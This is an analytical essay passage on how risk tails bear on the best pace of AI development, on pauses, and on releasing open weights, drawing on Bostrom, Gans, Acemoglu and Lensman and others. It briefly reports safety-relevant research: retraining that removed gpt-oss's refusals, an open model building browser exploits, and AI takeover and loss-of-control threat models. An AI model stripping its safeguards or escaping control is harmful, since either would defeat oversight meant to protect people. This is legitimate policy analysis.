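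The value of keeping options open depends on whose losses count. On an impersonal view, deaths during a delay are a grave loss, but humanity can still launch later, whereas extinction removes every later choice. On a person-affecting view, the people who die lose everything they could have gained, so a delay may forfeit a large share of the total benefit. Waiting can still be right on this view. If the laboratory has a perfect test, it should wait unless the delay destroys more than half of the gain, since 0.8 × 50 is 40. If the test misses half of unsafe systems, the threshold falls to a quarter of the gain.

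### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to the spread of AI through an economy. In their model, a risk-neutral planner decides when each sector should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, sectors that haven't switched are safe, but some that have switched can't go back. The harm grows with the technology's capabilities.

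The planner learns simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and this happens equally fast whether every sector uses AI or none does. A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds:

chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × size of the resulting loss

In their main illustration, the planner initially sees a 20% chance that the new technology will ever cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the harm would be between one and five times what those sectors produce. The planner's estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with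 2% for the old one, every sector has switched after about 40 years. If it improves faster, by 3.8% a year, this takes almost 60 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should take longer to spread. Faster improvement would make a disaster more harmful, and it puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. This result holds only if the harm would exceed the benefits. In sectors where the harm would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner. Their formula also implies that, with faster improvement, the least dangerous sectors start switching after about 9 years instead of 18, even though the most dangerous ones finish later.

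The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight as forecasts. The illustration assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing, which explains part of the delay. The new technology's growth rate must also stay below the 4% discount rate, which excludes the 10% growth that Jones considers. The more durable result is that private firms that bear only part of the harm adopt too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong order, because the uses most dangerous to society may be quite safe for the firm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and letting the others choose freely.

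### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets a very different answer. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that people find out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so it rises from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

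Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 and a harm of either 3 or nothing in each of two periods, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below a third. At 40%, they would refuse, because the expected result is −0.2 in each period. But if people can abandon AI as soon as they discover harm, adopting it fully is worthwhile. They lose 0.2 on average in the first period, then have a 60% chance of learning that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the second. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.34. With the option to abandon AI, adopting it is better than refusing for any chance of harm up to about 49%.

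If people can't abandon AI once they have adopted it, learning pulls optimists and pessimists towards each other. At a 30% chance of harm, someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, while someone who expected to learn from use would start with about 59% of the economy. At 35%, the first person would refuse AI altogether, and the second would start with about 46%. Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory, where evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology:

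| Effect of learning on early adoption | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| Learning in a laboratory | No effect | Slower for optimists, no effect for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even if they expected to learn nothing more. The table helps explain why people who agree about the danger can disagree about a pause. Some expect evidence to come from research, which gives them a reason to wait for it, while others expect to learn from experience with AI and so have a reason to start using it.

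### Which kind of learning applies to AI?

Fisher and Hanemann pointed out in 1985 that the case for preserving land is weaker if information comes only from developing it. An oil company has to drill a well to find out whether oil is there, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting it down. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, showed that the usual case for delay can vanish when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

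Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. Gans disagrees, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists his examples: the costs of misinformation, disruption to education, and whether AI will replace workers. These depend on how millions of people respond, which no laboratory can reproduce. But a laboratory can test whether an unreleased model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, so both sides may be right about different harms.

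Using AI is a poor way to learn whether it could cause extinction. In Gans's model, people who discover that AI is harmful suffer a loss and carry on. He is mainly concerned with familiar dangers, such as lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity. Use would give helpful warning of an AI takeover only if the problem first appeared in a form that people could survive and recognize. The same limit applies to liability, although Gans finds in a later paper that it often works better than restrictions imposed in advance.

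The choice also depends on how much use it takes to learn something. Gans assumes that doubling early use doubles the chance of finding a problem. Fisher and Hanemann thought the policy implications depended crucially on this relationship, since returns might diminish sharply. If using AI in 5% of workplaces revealed nearly everything that universal use would, the best plan would be a small trial followed by a pause to study the results. Gans favours something similar in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors could make sense if early use helps people learn. His practical advice and theirs therefore differ less than their models do, at least for reversible uses. A company can withdraw an online service after a bad trial, but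 it can't recall published weights.

### Who will exercise the option?

Option value is also part of a broader argument for preventing extinction. Someone who suspects that humanity's future will contain more misery than happiness may still want humanity to survive, because extinction is irreversible, while survivors could later work out whether the future was worth having and change course if it wasn't.

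Suppose survival leads to a future worth 100 with a 60% chance and one worth −100 with a 40% chance, while extinction is worth 0. If nobody ever changes course, survival has an expected value of 20. If people always recognize a bad future in advance and can switch to an outcome worth 0, the expected value rises to 60, so the option to change course adds 40.

The objection is that people are least likely to use the option in the futures where it would help most. The rulers of a future with vast suffering probably wouldn't care about it, or would have made themselves impossible to remove. If people would choose wisely in 90% of the good futures but only 10% of the bad ones, they would choose wisely 58% of the time overall, but the option would add only 4 because it does nothing in the good futures. MacAskill expects that a surviving humanity would achieve less than a tenth of what it could,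 which also suggests that people often use their options badly.

One reply is that some bad futures would come from mistakes rather than bad motives. People might create digital minds without knowing that the minds suffer, and stop when they find out. If half the bad futures came from such mistakes, and people corrected 80% of them, the option would add 16 even if nobody corrected the rest. People alive today can also improve the odds by spreading power more widely and keeping any one group from making its values permanent.

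This reply gives the option some value, but whether that is enough depends on how good the future would be without it. If the odds were reversed, with a 60% chance of the bad future, survival would be worth −20 unless people changed course. They would have to avoid at least a third of the bad futures to make survival better than extinction. Someone this pessimistic can't rely on option value without evidence that future decision makers will be informed and decent.

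The objection is weaker against a delay of a year or two to test an AI system, because most of the people who will make the decision after the test are already in charge, and outsiders can judge whether they have heeded warnings before. Control could still pass to someone more reckless in the meantime. In the launch example, suppose the test is perfect but there is an even chance that whoever is then in charge will ignore it. Waiting is still worth 52, compared with 40 for launching now. Launching now is better only if the chance that the test will be ignored is above 80%.

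## How do the tails change the best pace of development?

The best pace for AI development, like the value of waiting, depends on whose losses count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for safety over speed from an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. But he finds that even very high risks can be worth taking on a person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now.

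### The price of a second's delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by estimating how many lives delay would prevent. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. He estimates that an advanced civilization could run 10⁴² computer operations a second around each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Even with no digital minds and only 10 billion people around each star, a second's delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

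Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though they seem to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses at most about a billionth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total in expectation, so it is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

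The size of the upside tail makes no difference to this comparison. If the future could be a thousand times better, a year's delay and a percentage point of risk would both reduce its value by a thousand times as much. The discount rate does matter. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year loses about 1% of its value with each year of delay, so they would accept at most about a year's delay to cut risk by one percentage point.

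The 10 million years is the length of delay that a reduction in risk would be worth. It isn't evidence that delay would reduce risk, and humanity also faces other dangers while it waits.

### When to launch if waiting is dangerous too

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those other dangers against the danger from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Waiting allows more safety research, which makes the eventual launch less dangerous, but each year without superintelligence also brings some chance of extinction from causes such as engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence could help prevent. In the model, it is best to wait as long as the chance of a safe launch grows each year by a percentage larger than the annual risk of extinction from other causes.

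Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of causing extinction, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. If other dangers add up to 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile for about 29 years, until the risk from AI falls to 0.9%. If they add up to 0.5% a year, the best time to launch is after about 14 years, at a risk of 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a few percent risk of extinction.

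The forum post *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a simpler test, in which delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other risks combined. This test leaves out the speed of safety research, which matters because waiting doesn't make AI safer if nobody is making progress on safety.

Binder also warns that larger gambles make sense for selfish people than for humanity. As a result, sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk. For instance, if a technique cut a reckless developer's risk from 30% to 15%, that developer might launch at once, before a more careful one had reduced the risk to 1%.

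### Surgery for everyone alive

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom counts only people who exist now. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a small daily risk of dying, which adds up over time. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, the patient gains many healthy years. Similarly, most people alive today will die within decades, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

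Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

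The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Once people can wait for safety research, the acceptable risk is usually much lower. A year's wait gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. At a 50% risk, waiting a year therefore lowers the chance of reaching the long life by about 1.25 percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting also raises that chance by 5 points, so it is worthwhile. At a 20% risk, the loss and the gain are both about 2 points, so it is nearly time to launch.

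Bostrom calculates the best delay for a range of cases, including these:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 99% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
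| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. In the column for a 50% risk, progress of 1% a year removes only half a percentage point in the first year, too little to justify the wait. Progress of 90% a year cuts the risk to about 1% within 20 months, and waiting longer gains little. The longest delay in that column comes at 10% a year. The exception is when the risk is so high that almost any improvement is worth waiting for, as at 99%, where slow progress favours waiting for decades.

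Binder's rule and this model have nearly the same structure. They differ mainly in the annual risk of waiting, which is the risk of extinction for humanity as a whole but the risk of death for a person. With a 20% risk from AI and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 29 years for humanity and 8 months for a person.

### Discounting, better lives and the curve in life-years

Most of the benefit in this model comes centuries from now, so discounting reduces it sharply. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching. With safety progress of 1% a year, it changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. Discounting makes almost no difference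 when progress is fast. With a 50% risk that halves each year, the best delay is 3.9 years with or without discounting.

Superintelligence might also make each year of life better. This heavier upside tail would shorten the best delay, but not to zero. If life became twice as good, the best delay at a 50% risk and 10% progress would fall from 11.3 years to 6.7, with the same 3% discounting. Even if life became infinitely good, people should wait about 3.6 years by Bostrom's formula. The reward will still be available after a delay, so once it is large enough, only the chance of living to receive it matters.

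So far each added year of life has counted the same. But few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom allows for this with a CRRA curve whose γ is 0.26, a typical value in research on how people value their health. Without discounting, 1,400 years are then worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. In the example with doubled quality of life, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. If the initial risk is 20% instead of 50%, it rises from nothing to 1.1 years. The risk at launch is still considerable, about 21% in the first case and 18% in the second.

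Bostrom's γ determines how quickly extra years of life lose value, so it isn't comparable with the γ in Charles Jones's model, which determines how quickly extra consumption within a year loses value. Jones counts each additional year of life in full. The same person could have a γ of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for length of life, so Bostrom's low figure doesn't imply that he thinks people are more willing to gamble with their income than Jones thinks they are.

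### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before a deployable superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the real one and use it to help with their work, until they have solved the easier problems. Bostrom therefore divides the time into phases. In one scenario, the system already exists and safety work reduces the risk at these annual rates:

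- 70% for the first 0.3 years
- 25% for the next year
- 5% for the five years after that
- 2% from then on

If launching AI now would carry a 5% risk of killing everyone, the best pause is 3.6 months. It is 1.3 years if the risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when progress in reducing the risk slows. The first 1.3 years remove about half of the risk, while the next five remove less than a quarter of what is left. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause therefore still leaves a 26% chance that the launch kills everyone.

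The slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from letting people in the model also choose how soon the system arrives. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, and the system would normally take five years to arrive, during which safety work would reduce the risk by 5% a year. People would skip all five years, then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%, compared with 20% if they had let the five years pass first. They accept the extra 6 points because they would otherwise have a 12% chance of dying during those five years. On Bostrom's impersonal figures from 2003, avoiding 6 points of extinction risk would be worth a delay of more than 60 million years.

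Hurrying makes sense only if the pause follows. If competition forced people to launch as soon as they could, the risk would be 50% after rushing and 39% after taking the full five years. Christiano's doubt that laboratories could stop during a rapid acceleration is therefore a serious problem for this strategy. The model also assumes that a system built in a hurry is no more dangerous at the start than one built slowly.

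The best timing differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, while young and healthy people can wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier date. If a life is essentially complete at about 70, however, it would favour a later one, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this idea, arguing that people find extra years unattractive mostly because of the poor health that comes with old age.

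### What the model leaves out

Many readers rejected the person-affecting premise. One compared the analysis to advice for someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the premise all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The reader agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

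The reader seems right that a little concern for the future changes the results a great deal. Another reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the undiscounted case, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, that would extend the best delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This covers only concern for relatives who are already alive, not the wish to have descendants or for humanity to continue.

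Others objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could postpone the best launch date considerably. If the system already exists and the initial risk is 50%, lowering the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds before launch would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. He adds that if people expected a treatment to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with about the same risk of dying as they now face over 10 years.

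His critics wanted him to estimate how likely such a breakthrough is and include it in the main results, which assume none will come. He replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, that is one more reason to pause late, once such AI is available.

The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Several readers feared that AI, or people who controlled it, could keep others alive in misery or servitude. The 97% cutoff would fall to 49% if every catastrophe meant 1,400 years as bad as the good years are good, or if only a tenth did but suffering counted ten times as much as happiness. The launch dates would also move later, since safety work would prevent something worse than death.

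### How a pause could backfire

Even if a delay would be best in theory, an actual pause might make things worse. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ended. Enforcement might require a powerful control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban.

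The last possibility matters even on the impersonal view. If humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe. A pause with a 2% chance of becoming permanent would then have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and they can't all apply to the same pause. Stricter worldwide enforcement makes a permanent ban more likely but leaves fewer places for AI development to move to. One reader thought a pause in 2023 would have been too early, but one in 2026 would not.

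The type of pause also matters. Bostrom most favours a leading developer using up its own lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and a shift to military work. An international ban would reduce the danger of national exemptions but make the pause more likely to become permanent. If two countries were about equally advanced, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

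### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. As Bostrom describes their position, they want an international treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help.

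Yudkowsky and Soares could reach this conclusion from ethical premises close to those of Bostrom's model. At a 99% risk with no safety progress, the best choice in the model is also never to launch. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best delay is 36 years, or 97 years with 3% discounting. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore support a long ban if they share Yudkowsky and Soares's estimates. The main dispute is over how dangerous superintelligence would be and how fast researchers can make it safer.

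Other advocates of a pause don't assume near-certain doom. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Christiano called for a pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and security are in a much better state. Lifland sees an immediate pause partly as a way to show China that the United States is serious, and would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. His plan addresses Bostrom's worries that a pause could become permanent and that it could let a rival that refuses to stop take the lead.

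Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He cites the lost benefits, the danger of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first, and his belief that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about safety instead of arguing for it. That optimism most needs defending, because Lifland also wants to avoid losing to China and still favours a pause.

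Amodei does want to slow down, though. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop. After reading Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. His comparison assumes that a stopped car is safe, whereas Bostrom's patient is dying while the surgeon waits. Both comparisons assume an answer to the main question of how dangerous it is to wait.

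### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic's training delay is a small, real example of a leading developer using up its lead. The company postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the top US developers usually trail one another by only a few months, and their lead over China is seldom longer than 6 to 12 months.

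The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but the figure would still be far below six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can improve algorithms while the large training run is delayed and use the improvements when it starts.

Estimates for other measures are larger. Lifland also considers Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new top model to improve later ones, and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that, starting in January 2027, companies use no more than 15% of their computing power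 to make AI more capable.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | Runaway acceleration of AI progress | About a year |

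Gould and Bostock explain that the waiting periods have a limited effect because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two that he has said could greatly reduce the risk. Larsen and Dean think even their own cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up something more durable.

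All these figures come from one group or its model, and Lifland notes that his estimates are medians of wide distributions. The figures also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent theft of its weights, the delay could be worth much more than three days, because a thief would otherwise gain all of the company's progress at once.

The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Suppose the risk is 20% and a six-week delay postpones a launch by the full six weeks. On Bostrom's figures, the delay would lower the risk by about 2.6 percentage points if it came just after a deployable system existed, but by only 0.1 points if it came years earlier. Each person's chance of dying during those weeks is about 0.3%, so on the person-affecting view only the later delay is worthwhile. Amodei believes AI has already reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". If he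 is right, delays are worth much more now than they were a few years ago.

### When rivals keep going

One company can postpone the first dangerous system by no more than its own lead, because after that a rival will build it. If a developer is three months ahead, a six-week delay to its progress postpones the system by six weeks. If it is one month ahead, the same delay postpones the system by only one month and lets a rival take the lead, and if it is already behind, the delay doesn't postpone the system at all.

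Losing the lead is harmful if the rival is less careful. Suppose the leader could launch now with a 10% risk of extinction, or wait six months and lower it to 8%, while the rival would launch with a 20% risk. If *q* is the chance that the rival launches first, the total risk after waiting is 8% + 12% × *q*. Waiting is safer only if *q* is less than one in six. But if the rival's risk were also 10%, waiting would be safer unless the rival was certain to launch first. The argument for racing therefore depends on evidence that the rival is both close behind and more dangerous.

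The upside tail can strengthen that argument. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a successful launch by the rival would produce a future only half as good, perhaps because the rival is an authoritarian state. The leader's expected value is 0.9K if it launches now and 0.92K − 0.52*q*K if it waits, so it should wait only if *q* is below about 4%. A government that expects a much worse future if its rival succeeds will thus accept a considerable risk of extinction to stay ahead. If the rival's government reasons the same way, both will hurry and face the higher risk.

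A company can reduce this problem if its example changes what rivals do, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example above, if the leader's delay led the rival to cut its own risk from 20% to 15%, waiting would be safer for any *q* below about 29%, instead of 17%. Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

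Limits that bind every developer at once would avoid the problem more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a metric of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than some other measures, partly because developers could build very capable models that score badly on the chosen metric. To gain many years, any limit would also have to include China, since the US lead is far shorter than that in Lifland's view.

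## How do the tails change the case for releasing models openly?

Publishing a model's weights helps rivals catch up, so it can use up the lead that a careful developer needs in order to pause. Publication is also permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: more people can get them, users can modify them more freely, users can run them on their own machines, developers can't withdraw them, and developers can't monitor what people do with them.

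Releasing a model openly resembles a convex bet, because thousands of people can try uses the developer never considered, abandon the failures and copy the successes. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

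For a bold bet to be safe, its losses must also be capped, and releasing a model openly doesn't cap them. If a million people each gain one unit of benefit from a model and one more person uses it to do two million units of harm, the release does more harm than good, even though almost everyone benefited. The developer of an open model can't cut off that person's access after a first attempt, as the developer of a closed model might be able to.

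### The case for openness

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread the power to decide how AI behaves, because users can change what a model refuses to do instead of leaving that decision to its developer alone. Open models also encourage competition and make it less likely that thousands of products depend on a single model and fail together. Researchers need weights for several kinds of safety work, and they can't reproduce results on a closed model once its developer retires it. These benefits have limits, since weights don't reveal the training data and open developers learn less from their users than closed ones do.

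Some advocates of open release consider concentrated power the main danger. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that proprietary systems controlling what everyone sees are a greater short-term danger than "any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open ones. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) likewise thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

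In the running example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a small group monopolizes AI, which leaves a future worth 2 instead of the ordinary 10. If openness halves that chance, it adds 0.05 × 8, or 0.4. This gain would justify raising the risk of extinction by up to four percentage points. If the risk were instead a future of suffering worth −100, the gain would justify raising it by only about a third of a point. But a monopoly could also produce such a future, in which case halving its chance would add 5.5 and the case for openness would be much stronger. A heavy downside tail therefore favours closed models only if misuse or loss of control is more likely than tyranny to lead to the worst futures.

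In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others warned US policymakers that "premature restrictions" on open models would push users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes its models, argues that open weights let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old, neglected systems (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026).

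### The case against

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts many of these benefits but warns that publication creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" if a model has dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that some further training of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making it less capable.

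Openness also helps attackers exploit the delay between finding a security flaw and protecting users from it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study by the group in which an open model, GLM-5.3, started from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The same model could help Firefox's developers find flaws, but Moonshot's argument about defence holds only if defenders can also get their fixes to users before attackers use them.

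### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first systematic analysis of these trade-offs. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and ideas promptly, but most of his arguments also apply to releasing model weights. He asked how openness would affect efforts to make advanced AI do what its designers intend and to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

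His main worry was that openness would make the race closer and so shrink the lead that a careful developer could use to pause. A small lead also discourages safety measures that make a system slower, because using them could mean falling behind. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Openness could also make AI safer by letting outsiders examine it. Bostrom suggests that outside help may benefit safety research more than capability research, because developers can measure performance and so are less likely to fool themselves about it than about safety. Outsiders may also have less selfish reasons for taking part.

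Openness makes it harder for one group to monopolize AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom objects that if attack is much easier than defence, as it might be with engineered microbes, every additional person with the technology makes disaster more likely. He adds that many AI systems would not necessarily keep one another in check, because copies of one published model could all have the same flaw. He also expected that when everyone has the algorithms, power would go to whoever has the most computers. Few people today have the hardware to run a model with trillions of parameters, which limits how far open weights can spread power.

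Bostrom's conclusion, like his advice on pace, depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, any speed-up counts in favour of openness. On the impersonal view, existential risk matters more, and he thought a closer race would probably increase it. He favoured openness about safety methods, goals and plans, but was much more doubtful about publishing technical details when advanced AI is near.

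He considered starting open and closing later, but noted that a policy people can reverse is not a credible promise to share. Publishing a model's weights partly solves this problem because nobody can take them back, though the developer can still keep its next model closed.

### The marginal risk test

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds, through deliberate misuse, to the risk that closed models and older technologies already pose. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a web search, its marginal risk is low, however alarming the instructions are. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the six steps:

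1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Show how much risk the release would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most earlier studies had not measured the added risk. This finding does not show that the risk was low.

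OpenAI applied a version of the test before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked whether attackers could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both. Wallace and colleagues trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, and even that version scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly every biology test. On most of those tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the released version. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

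The result of the test depends on which models the new one is compared with. OpenAI's second question compared gpt-oss with other open models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it set itself a looser rule against publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An open model could match the best closed one and still pass, even though the closed model's developer can monitor its use and ban users. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was far behind the best US models at hacking but ahead of every other open model. It would therefore pass Moonshot's rule and fail a strict version of OpenAI's.

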